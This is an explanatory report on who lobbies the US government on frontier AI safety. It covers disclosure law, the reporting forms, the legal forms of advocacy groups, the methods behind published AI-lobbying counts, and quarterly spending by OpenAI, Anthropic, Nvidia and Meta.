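# Who lobbies on frontier AI safety in the United States: lobbying filings, trade associations and front groups

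## How lobbying is disclosed and what legal forms the groups take

Lobbying is the attempt to influence lawmakers and government officials, usually through paid representatives. The US Constitution protects it as a form of petitioning the government. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups now lobby over frontier AI safety rules, which are laws aimed at severe risks from the most capable AI models. Such laws might require testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. Some of these organisations want such rules, some want weaker ones, and some want preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Federal law sets no general limit on what a company may spend on lobbying. It relies on disclosure, and the requirements are split among lobbying, tax and election law, each with its own forms and deadlines.

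The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) covers lobbying of the federal government. It requires lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter on their clients, the issues they lobby on and the money involved. Anyone can look up the filings online for free. State laws cover lobbying of state governments, and they differ a good deal from state to state.

### Who has to register

The basic unit of lobbying disclosure is the lobbying contact, meaning a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about legislation, regulation, a federal programme or a nomination. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, lists the covered officials, who include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President,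 top department officials, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered, however senior, so a company can discuss model testing with an agency's career scientists without making a lobbying contact. The Act also exempts testimony before a congressional committee, comments in a public rulemaking, and speeches and articles for the general public.

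A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and they spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include the contacts themselves and the research, planning and coordination behind them. For a full-time employee, 20 percent of a quarter is about thirteen working days. For an outside consultant, only time spent on that client counts, so a consultant who works ten hours for a company and spends two of them on lobbying reaches the 20 percent threshold.

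A single person must meet all the conditions to count as a lobbyist. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns.

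Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm need not register for a client that brings in $3,500 or less a quarter. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* confirms these thresholds, which took effect on 1 January 2025. They should hold until 2029, when the next inflation adjustment is due according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). Anyone who exceeds the threshold has 45 days to register, and each quarterly report is due 20 days after the quarter ends.

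An organisation that employs its own lobbyists files a single quarterly report of its total lobbying expenses. A hired lobbying firm files a separate quarterly report for each client, showing the income it received from that client. Both use Form LD-2.

### One report, field by field

Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, filed a fairly full example on 20 April 2026, covering January to March. It names Anthropic as both registrant and client, which marks it as an in-house report. The expenses line gives $1,560,000. That is a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000, as the form requires for any amount of $5,000 or more. (Smaller amounts get only a tick in a box. The rounding can distort small contracts badly: a firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000.)

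The issue pages come next, each headed by a code from a fixed list. The list has no code for artificial intelligence, so Anthropic used CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology) and DEF (defense). The filer describes its specific issues under each code in free text. Anthropic's CPI page has sixteen entries. Three are numbered bills: the KIDS Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Anthropic noted that its interest in the last was in export controls and in distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Other entries cover the annual defense bill, a Commerce Department rule on AI exports, military procurement, energy and health care. The entry closest to frontier AI safety rules is "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could equally refer to a testing mandate, a preemption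 bill or a voluntary standard. The SCI page repeats all sixteen entries, and the DEF page repeats eleven.

After the issues, the form lists the bodies that the lobbyists contacted, in this case the House, the Senate and the White House Office, and then the lobbyists. Anthropic listed seven lobbyists, three of them new. The form requires any covered government job that a new lobbyist held in the previous twenty years. One of the three had worked for a member of the House until that January, and another had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. The last fields, for foreign entities, affiliated organisations and lobbyists' criminal convictions, are empty.

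The amount of detail in a filing depends heavily on the filer. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June uses seven codes, names twelve numbered bills and adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted. Its narrower pages are more useful. The health care, energy and consumer safety pages list only the two chambers of Congress, so the company's contacts with the White House that quarter presumably concerned something else. But many of the notes beside the bills add nothing. The note after the title of the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described one of its issues for the last quarter of 2025 only as "Artificial intelligence, copyright" on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form*. Both descriptions fall short of the guidance, under which a bare bill number is inadequate and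 the public should be able to understand the specific issue from the description without looking elsewhere.

### What the form leaves out

The LD-2's largest omission is the filer's position. The form has no field for whether the filer supported a bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed, so two organisations on opposite sides of an AI safety bill can file the same words. Researchers have to find positions elsewhere. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used 52,000 news articles and press releases to learn where 836 large companies stood on nine partisan issues. Of those companies, 78 percent had filed at least one lobbying report between 2008 and 2025.

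The form also doesn't break down spending by issue; it gives only a total for the quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, with a focus on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among other issues. The filing doesn't show how much went to each. This problem is worse for headline "AI lobbying" figures for companies with many interests, because most of the money may have gone to lobbying on taxes or trade.

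Lobbying filings do not name the officials whom lobbyists met. For Congress, they identify only the chamber, so a reader cannot tell whether a lobbyist saw the chair of the relevant committee or a junior aide, or how often. The filings may also omit some lobbied bills. In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained a text classifier to distinguish lobbied bills from others and found many that resembled lobbied bills but appeared in no filing. The classifier was wrong on about one bill in five, so this is at most weak evidence of omissions.

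The LDA's definition of lobbying activities excludes grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers, for example through advertising. In the guidance's example, a corporation that wants a road built has to report what it pays a firm to help write the lobbying plan, but not what it pays for media advertisements telling citizens to contact their representatives. The quarterly total may therefore show only a small part of the cost of a campaign that runs mostly on television and social media.

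A former official who advises on strategy but never contacts a covered official does not count as a lobbyist. If the client is a registrant, it should include the adviser's fee in its reported lobbying total when the advice supports lobbying contacts, but nobody has to publish the adviser's name. Bloomberg Government, which ranks lobbying firms by revenue, warns that its figures leave out the work of "advisers who avoid the lobbyist label". Work below the registration thresholds also goes undisclosed, which matters more for small advocacy groups than for large companies.

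### Why the totals overlap

The Clerk of the House reads the Act as requiring an organisation's in-house total to cover everything it spends on lobbying activities, including in-house lobbyists' salaries, overhead, research, a chief executive's travel to a single meeting, and all payments to outside lobbying firms, whether or not those firms file their own reports. The in-house total should therefore be larger than the fees that the outside firms report, and adding the two counts those fees twice.

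Legis1, a site that tracks legislation and lobbying, estimated Anthropic's lobbying spending since March 2023 at $4.94 million by adding $3.92 million from the company's in-house reports to $1.02 million from its outside firms' reports. This probably counts most of the $1.02 million twice, because it is already included in the $3.92 million. Only fees from before March 2024, when Anthropic's own registration took effect, should be added to the in-house total. A company with no lobbyists of its own files no reports, so the best available figure for its spending is the sum of its outside firms' reports.

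The dues that businesses pay to their trade associations cause a second overlap. A company that files in-house reports must find out what portion of its dues each association uses for lobbying and include that portion in its own total. The association also reports that money as its own expenses. An industry total that adds the amounts reported by companies, associations and outside firms can therefore be well above actual spending.

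Comparisons between filers also depend on the reporting method each one chooses. Anthropic chose Method A, which uses the LDA's own definitions. Charities may instead choose Method B, and businesses and trade associations Method C, which let them reuse the lobbying figure they calculate for tax purposes. The tax definitions include grassroots lobbying and the lobbying of state governments, and filers who use them may not subtract those items. An association that uses Method C may look like a bigger federal lobbyist than a company that uses Method A, when part of the difference is advertising or state lobbying. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, adds that some organisations wrongly include state lobbying or other legal work in their reports.

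### The legal forms

An organisation's tax status determines how much it may lobby, what it may do in elections and who can find out where its money came from, but not whether it must register under the LDA. Most of the non-profit groups trying to influence AI law take one of three forms, each named after its paragraph in section 501(c) of the tax code. Super PACs are defined by election law.

| Form | Who pays | Funders on the public record | Lobbying | Elections |
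|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Individuals, foundations, companies; gifts are tax-deductible | No general duty to name them | A limited share of spending | Forbidden to take sides |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Individuals, companies, other non-profits; no charitable deduction | No general duty to name them | Unlimited | Permitted, if not the main activity |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Member businesses, through dues | No general duty to name them | Unlimited | Permitted, if not the main activity |
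| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, non-profits | Every donor above $200 a year | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |

A charity may lobby, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of what it does. Since "substantial" has no fixed meaning, many charities choose a numerical test instead. It lets them spend 20 percent of their first $500,000 of annual expenditure on lobbying and a falling share after that, up to a limit of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the amount allowed may go to grassroots lobbying. Non-partisan research does not count towards the limit even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill, so a think tank can publish a good deal about AI legislation without coming near it. Private foundations face a penalty tax on lobbying and tend to give general support to charities instead.

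Charities that want to do more lobbying often set up a separate social welfare group with a similar name and some of the same staff. The social welfare group can spend its whole budget on lobbying. It can also campaign for or against candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity. It does not have to publish its donors' names, and since 2020 it has not had to give them to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The same disclosure rules apply to trade associations, though many choose to list their members on their websites.

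A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report to the Federal Election Commission at least twice a year, or at least quarterly in an election year, and identify its donors. Formally, this makes it the most transparent of the four, but if a donor is a social welfare group, the public learns only that group's name, not which people or companies fund it.

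### Form 990 and the tax on dues

Form 990, the public annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the IRS, fills some of these gaps after a delay. It lists revenue, spending, the pay of directors and senior staff, and the largest outside contractors. A separate schedule covers lobbying and political spending. Very small organisations file a shorter version, or an electronic postcard with hardly any financial detail.

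Large donors appear on a separate schedule, but charities, social welfare groups and trade associations can all withhold the names from the public copy. Searching the giver's tax return often works better. A non-profit must list the domestic organisations to which it granted more than $5,000, and private foundations list all their grants. This does not work for companies, which do not file Form 990, so a payment from an AI developer to a social welfare group may not appear in any public document from either side.

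The return is due four and a half months after the organisation's financial year ends, with a six-month extension on request. A group that uses the calendar year and received its first large gift in January 2026 can therefore wait until November 2027 to publish the accounts that include that gift. A state legislature can introduce, amend and pass an AI bill in much less time.

Businesses can normally deduct trade association dues, but section 162(e) of the tax code bars them from deducting the portion spent on lobbying or political campaigns. The association must either tell its members what share of their dues is non-deductible or pay a 21 percent "proxy tax" on the lobbying money itself. If a company pays $100,000 in dues and the association estimates the lobbying share at 30 percent, the company cannot deduct $30,000, which adds $6,300 to its tax bill at the federal corporate rate. Associations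 often print the percentage on invoices or membership pages. The percentage is a useful check on how much of an association's work is lobbying, but it includes state and grassroots lobbying and is not broken down by subject.

### When a sponsor has to be named

A front group is one whose public identity conceals who funds or directs it. People often dispute the label, since nearly every coalition has some members who pay more than others. The LDA does not use the term, but it requires some disclosure of the organisations behind a coalition. When a coalition or association hires lobbyists, the form names it as the client and does not list its members by default. The registrant must, however, list as an affiliated organisation any outside organisation that both contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it.

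Both halves have to hold. The guidance counts choosing the lobbyists, setting legislative priorities, designing strategy or leading the formation of a coalition as active participation. Paying dues, attending the annual meeting, receiving reports and answering the odd request for expertise all count as passive. The worked examples show how much turns on this:

- Ten organisations form a coalition and put in $50,000 each. A vice president of one member belongs to the informal group that directs strategy. The registrant must name that member.
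- An association has 100 members, each paying $30,000 a month towards its lobbying. One of them attends the annual conference, hands over its list of legislative priorities and answers occasional questions. The registrant need not name it, although it contributes $90,000 a quarter.
- An association has 1,000 members who pay $1,000 a month each. One sits on the committee that plans the lobbying. The registrant need not name it either, because it gives less than $5,000 in the quarter.

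The rule has other exceptions. The registrant may leave a participating member off the form if the client's public website lists it as a member or contributor and the form gives the web address, unless that member plans, supervises or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The guidance sets that threshold at roughly 20 percent of the control. The Act also defines an organisation as a person or entity other than an individual, so the rule does not cover a rich donor who gives in his own name, even if he chooses the lobbyists. The rule applies only to lobbying activities under the LDA, so money for advertising or for a campaign in a state legislature does not trigger it.

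Outsiders cannot readily check whether filers apply the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tried to do so in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). Four of the lobbyists GAO interviewed said they had worked with affiliated organisations, and one of the four had not disclosed it. GAO had to take the other lobbyists at their word because no independent source exists to check their answers against.

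### How far filers comply

That finding comes from the GAO's nineteenth annual review of the LDA, published on 30 June 2026. The auditors drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, leaving out reports with no activity or with less than $5,000. They interviewed the filers and asked for documents to support each field.

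Filers documented their income or expenses more often than any other item, doing so for an estimated 94 percent of reports. Only about 2 percent of those reports were off by $10,000 or more. The share with full documentation was 87 percent for issue codes, 84 percent for contacts with the Senate, 82 percent for the House, 81 percent for federal agencies and 80 percent for lobbyists' names. These estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for the agencies. An undocumented entry is not necessarily false, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep records.

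Disclosure was weakest for lobbyists' earlier government jobs, which an estimated 22 percent of reports may not have disclosed properly. The auditors also compared 160 of lobbyists' half-yearly reports of political contributions with federal election data, and estimated that 7 percent of such reports omitted at least one contribution.

Disclosure rules are lightly enforced. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate can write to a filer who misses a report, and after 60 days without a proper response they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. That office received 12,391 referrals for filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 filers had submitted the missing report in about 46 percent of those cases. The law allows civil penalties of up to $200,000 per violation and prison terms of up to five years, but officials reported no civil or criminal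 enforcement action against a lobbyist in 2025.

These figures cover only people who registered. The GAO has no mandate to look for lobbyists who should have registered but did not, or to check whether a report covered all the lobbying that took place. Its audit therefore gives reason to trust what filers disclosed, but does not measure how much federal lobbying went unreported.

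## How many organisations lobby the federal government on AI

Because the LDA form has no code for artificial intelligence, researchers count AI lobbying by searching the filings' free text for words such as "AI". Three organisations publish such counts. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, counts lobbyists and their clients. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, counts organisations. Bloomberg Government adds up what lobbying firms earn. All three found steep growth after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but none separates lobbying on frontier AI safety rules from other AI lobbying.

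### Lobbyists and their clients

In *Generative Influence*, written for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House filings from 2020 to 2025 for lobbying descriptions that mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centers, or a few related terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". Ninety percent of the lobbyists they found for 2025 matched on "artificial intelligence" or a variant of it.

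| Year | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist-client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

A lobbyist who reports AI work even once in a year counts toward that year's total. The last column counts each lobbyist once per AI client, so a consultant with five AI clients adds one to the first column and five to the last. The report loosely describes these lobbyist-client pairs as lobbyists whom clients "hired", so they can be mistaken for individual lobbyists. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, gave the number of pairs, 6,110, as the number of AI lobbyists in 2025. That would be 45 percent of all federal lobbyists instead of 26 percent.

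Most of the growth came from new clients. The number of clients more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, while the average number of AI lobbyists per client rose only from 5.5 to 6.0.

The total number of federal lobbyists grew much more slowly. OpenSecrets, whose totals Public Citizen used for the percentages, counted 12,663 in 2022 and 13,699 in 2025, a rise of about 1,000. The number who reported AI work rose by more than 2,200, so the number who reported none must have fallen by about 1,200. More than half of the growth in AI lobbyists therefore reflects a change in what lobbyists work on, or in how they describe it on the form. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, suggested the change is in how lobbyists describe their work. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), he said that if you used to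 lobby on tech policy, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

Tanglis and O'Grady also calculated that AI would rank fourth among lobbying issues, behind the federal budget, taxes and health. They concede the comparison is uneven. The ranking for other issues relies on the code that filers choose, whereas a text search finds mentions of AI under any code. A health company that lobbies on Medicare payments for AI diagnostics would therefore count under both health and AI.

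The report's search also misses some lobbying. A company that lists only "energy infrastructure" in its filing may well be lobbying on data centers, but it isn't counted. The count also excludes work before the regional power market operators that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees, where data center companies have become more active. Nor can the count establish the report's claim that the surge in lobbyists is to blame for Congress's failure to regulate AI, because the people counted had many other subjects to lobby on.

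### Why the counts of organisations differ

OpenSecrets found 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent from 2022, and 462 in 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The count probably looks flat because of when the 2024 figure was taken. *AI Lobby Expands*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenSecrets' count had risen by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024. If that rise is measured against all of 2023, more than 550 organisations were lobbying on AI by mid-2024, and the 462 must come from an earlier, shorter period.

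Public Citizen counted 594 clients in 2023, 29 percent more than OpenSecrets' 460. The gap is wider for 2022, when Public Citizen counted 304 and OpenSecrets' growth rate implies fewer than 160 organisations. The field therefore nearly tripled in one year by OpenSecrets' figures and nearly doubled by Public Citizen's.

The counts differ partly because of keywords. OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a company that wrote only about data centers or self-driving cars. Public Citizen finds more clients than OpenSecrets even though it counts some subsidiaries with their parents (Waymo with Google, Red Hat with IBM), which lowers its total.

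Public Citizen's own figures show how much a count can depend on method. According to The Hill, the group's 2024 edition counted 566 clients and 3,140 lobbyist-client pairs in 2023. The 2026 edition gives 594 and 3,555 for the same year. Tanglis and O'Grady point to data centers, which the earlier search left out, but these can hardly explain the whole difference. They found only 74 data center lobbyists in 2023, and the average AI lobbyist that year had 1.6 AI clients, so data centers should have added only about 120 of the 415 extra pairs. Other search terms, or changes in how the researchers matched names, presumably explain the rest.

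The safest way to use any of these counts is to follow one edition of one series over time. Comparing Public Citizen's 3,140 pairs for 2023, from the old edition, with its 6,110 for 2025, from the new one, would overstate the growth by more than 20 percentage points.

### What lobbying firms earn

Bloomberg Government, in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, estimated that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. It searched the firms' reports for 33 terms and added up the income on every report that matched. Besides "artificial intelligence", the terms include "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses", but not "data center". A report about power lines for a data center could therefore be in Public Citizen's count but not Bloomberg's, and the reverse could be true of a report about smart glasses.

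A bigger difficulty is that lobbying firms do not divide their income by issue. *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier's attempt to map AI lobbying from Senate data, examines a report by West Front Strategies, which earned $60,000 from Microsoft in the last quarter of 2024. One section covers emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post), privacy, and government surveillance. Another covers antitrust, and a third covers two patent bills.

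Bloomberg's method counts the whole $60,000 as AI income because the words "artificial intelligence" appear once. If the firm had divided its effort equally among the three sections, and then equally among the seven subjects in the first, AI's share would be about $2,900. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, or lower if AI came up only in passing. Bloomberg Government warns in its method note that the amounts may not be entirely attributable to AI.

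Bloomberg also leaves out in-house reports, which lowers its total. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported that Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, when its total lobbying spending was nearly $2.4 million. Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 out of $1.56 million. OpenAI paid them $330,000, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives its total as $1 million. In all three cases, Bloomberg's method counts only about a third of the company's lobbying spending. Some spending appears in neither kind of report. For example, the defense company TurbineOne uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for AI messaging strategy, but the firm is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

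The $130 million is about 2.5 percent of the $5.3 billion total for federal lobbying in Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025*. By Public Citizen's count, 26 percent of lobbyists worked on AI that year. Neither percentage measures AI's share of federal lobbying, because the first leaves out in-house work and includes fees for other subjects, and the second counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked only on AI.

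### Whether Bloomberg's figures form one series

Oprysko also reports that Bloomberg Government's most recent total was more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which conflicts with Bloomberg's earlier description of the $37.2 million that firms earned in the fourth quarter of 2025 as a record.

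The other published totals support the same conclusion. Bloomberg reported almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025, an average of just under $31 million a quarter. It also reported 38 percent growth for the fourth quarter, which puts the last quarter of 2024 at about $27 million. The first quarter of 2025 was therefore probably between $27 million and $31 million in the original series. Growth of 36 percent would put the first quarter of 2026 at between $37 million and $42 million, well short of $53 million.

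So the two sets of figures almost certainly come from different methods. Bloomberg may have widened its keyword list, for example to include data centers, or changed which fees it counts. Oprysko's article has no method note that would confirm this. Bloomberg had not raised its 2025 total either, since Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) still gave $130 million that May.

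Bloomberg's own year-on-year growth rates, which presumably compare equivalent figures, are 38 percent and 36 percent, suggesting fast and fairly steady growth. Because of the mismatch, multiplying the quarterly figure of $53 million by four would instead suggest a sharp acceleration, to $212 million a year, 63 percent more than in 2025.

Spending by the big companies continued to climb later in 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a spike in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These company totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so they do not extend Bloomberg's series.

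### Who the clients are

Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of Public Citizen's 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, or 82 percent. Tanglis and O'Grady sorted the corporate clients by primary industry:

- Software and services had 1,448 pairs and 200 clients, including Microsoft, Intuit and Adobe.
- Media and entertainment had 434 pairs and 54 clients. The standard industry classification puts Meta and Google here, next to News Corp, Netflix and Spotify.
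- Financial services had 382 pairs and 58 clients, among them cryptocurrency companies, card issuers and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- Defense had 259 pairs and 57 clients. The researchers assembled this group from several industries, so it overlaps with the others.

The report puts software's share of all AI lobbyists at 30 percent, but that seems to be its share of the corporate pairs alone. Its share of all 6,110 pairs is about 24 percent. By either measure, most AI lobbying comes from outside the software industry. Public Citizen's earlier report, *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found the same spread across finance, health care and telecommunications.

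A retailer with a large Washington staff can rank above a company that trains frontier models in the count of AI lobbyists, even if its filings mention AI only briefly. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest general business association, has the most AI lobbyists, with 91. The list of top clients also includes Walmart, Netflix, the medical device maker Medtronic and the American Hospital Association. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although it extends down to clients with 28 lobbyists.

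Many of these clients want something unrelated to safety. Record labels and publishers lobby over the use of copyrighted work to train models, and the Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Other companies want government contracts. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than any client in Bloomberg's analysis except Microsoft. Oprysko found that many of the more than 100 newcomers that quarter had no particular legislation in mind. Some were pitching to procurement officials, and others were paying to keep up with events in Washington.

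Keenan Austin Reed, who heads the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because every client now has AI in its business. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, gave the example of congressional staff who want to know whether AI software for farming is reliable. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that national security and infrastructure had overtaken social media and privacy as the main subjects of tech lobbying. The states had taken the lead on AI safety policy, and LDA filings do not cover state lobbying.

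For the same reason, the 82-to-18 percent split between corporate and non-corporate pairs does not measure the balance between opponents and supporters of AI regulation. The corporate side includes the record labels, which want tighter limits on AI developers, and Anthropic, which has listed AI safety standards among its lobbying subjects. The non-corporate side includes universities, which have their own interest in AI, as well as unions and advocacy groups.

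### How to count lobbying on safety

Searching for more specific words does not solve the problem. When Hillier tried to sort AI filings by topic, "safety" returned filings on both protecting children from harmful content and controlling misaligned AI, and technology companies lobby on both. Nearly all the matches for "preemption" concerned financial institutions, because the word had little to do with AI before mid-2025.

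Bill numbers are a good starting point for counting the organisations that lobby the federal government on AI. The Senate publishes lobbying filings in a standard format, and anyone can download them in bulk, so a researcher could build a count in a few steps.

The first step would be to read the text of the AI bills in Congress, since titles are a poor guide to content, and list those that would impose testing, safety plans or incident reporting on developers of the most capable models. Bills that would preempt state AI laws would go on a separate list. Each entry would need the bill's number, the number of any companion bill in the other chamber, and the short title, since some filers give only one of these. It would also need the dates of the relevant Congress, because bill numbers start again every two years.

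Searching by bill number alone overcounts AI lobbying on large bills. In 2025, for example, Republicans attached a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to their tax-and-spending bill, then removed it at the last minute. A search for that bill's number would return thousands of entries about taxes and health care. For such bills, researchers should count a filing only if the same entry also mentions AI or state AI laws, and should check the matches by hand.

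A tally of AI safety lobbying should count each client once, with subsidiaries merged into their parents, so that a company isn't counted again for each outside firm it hires. Dollar totals would mislead even more for safety than for AI in general, because they would assign a whole fee to a safety bill that may be one of twenty items on a report.

The result would be a minimum, because it would miss general entries that match no bill, such as Anthropic's on AI legislation, as well as lobbying on executive orders or on drafts that have no number yet. A researcher could also report a higher figure that includes clients with such general entries. The difference would indicate how much the first figure misses because of vague descriptions. Neither figure would distinguish supporters from opponents, except among the few filers who choose to state a position.

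## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta report

Keyword counts cover the whole field of AI lobbying. For a single company that employs its own lobbyists, a simpler figure is the quarterly total in its in-house report. The table gives these totals, in millions of dollars, for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models, for the AI chip designer Nvidia, and for Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. A dash means the sources below give no separate figure.

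| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | – | – | over 10 |
| 2024 | 1.76 | about 0.8 | about 0.7 | – |
| 2025, first quarter | 0.56 | 0.36 | about 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 2025, second quarter | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| 2025, third quarter | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 0.89 | about 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| **2025, whole year** | **2.99** | **3.1** | **4.9** | **26.29** |
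| 2026, first quarter | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| 2026, second quarter | 1.2 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 5.99 |
| 2026, third quarter | – | – | – | 5.9 |

OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin, an unsigned website that lists the company's reports by quarter. It would be a weak source on its own, but its entries for late 2025 match those in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and its four quarters for 2024 add up to the $1.76 million that PowerMap (2026) gives for the year. Most of the other quarterly figures come from Axios, which reviews the filings each quarter, for example in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2025 totals for Nvidia and Meta are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. For 2023, Henshall (2024) in TIME says only that Meta spent more than $10 million.

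The entries marked "about" are calculations. Anthropic's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 and Nvidia's for the first quarter are each company's annual total minus the other three quarters. Nvidia's 2024 figure is its 2025 total divided by seven, because its spending grew sevenfold. Anthropic's 2024 figure of about $0.8 million is Legis1's $3.92 million total for the company's in-house reports minus the $3.1 million for 2025. This assumes that Legis1 stopped counting at the end of 2025. It can't have stopped later, because the next quarter would have taken the total past $4.6 million. If it stopped earlier, Anthropic would have spent at least $1.6 million in 2024, more than three times the $500,000 it expected to spend that year according to *AI Lobby Expands*.

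Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the two AI labs. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's rose from $1.28 million to $3.53 million and OpenAI's from $1.18 million to $2.22 million. Meta's fell slightly, from about $13.8 million to $13.1 million. Nvidia tripled its spending in a single quarter in 2025, when it was lobbying on chip trade and export controls, and has since spent around $1.3 million a quarter.

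The labs' lobbying also started small. *AI Lobby Expands* reported that OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023. By mid-2024, the company had 15 contract lobbyists and a global affairs department of 35 people, many of whom probably never met the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbyist.

### The larger companies and Issue One's totals

The labs still spend little on lobbying compared with the established technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. Amazon spent about $4.4 million in each quarter.

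A company's lobbying total can cover far more than AI. Axios (2025) found that in one quarter of 2025 Amazon also lobbied on satellite communications, music licensing, taxes and telehealth. Anthropic spent almost all of its $1.97 million for the second quarter of 2026 on AI matters, but the AI share of Meta's $5.99 million is unclear.

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, publishes combined lobbying totals for a fixed set of technology companies and trade associations. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a total of $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $41.8 million for the first six months, 10 percent more than a year earlier. The second analysis's subheading mistakenly gives $41.8 million as the total for April to June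 alone, but the amounts the analysis lists for those three months add up to about $21.5 million.

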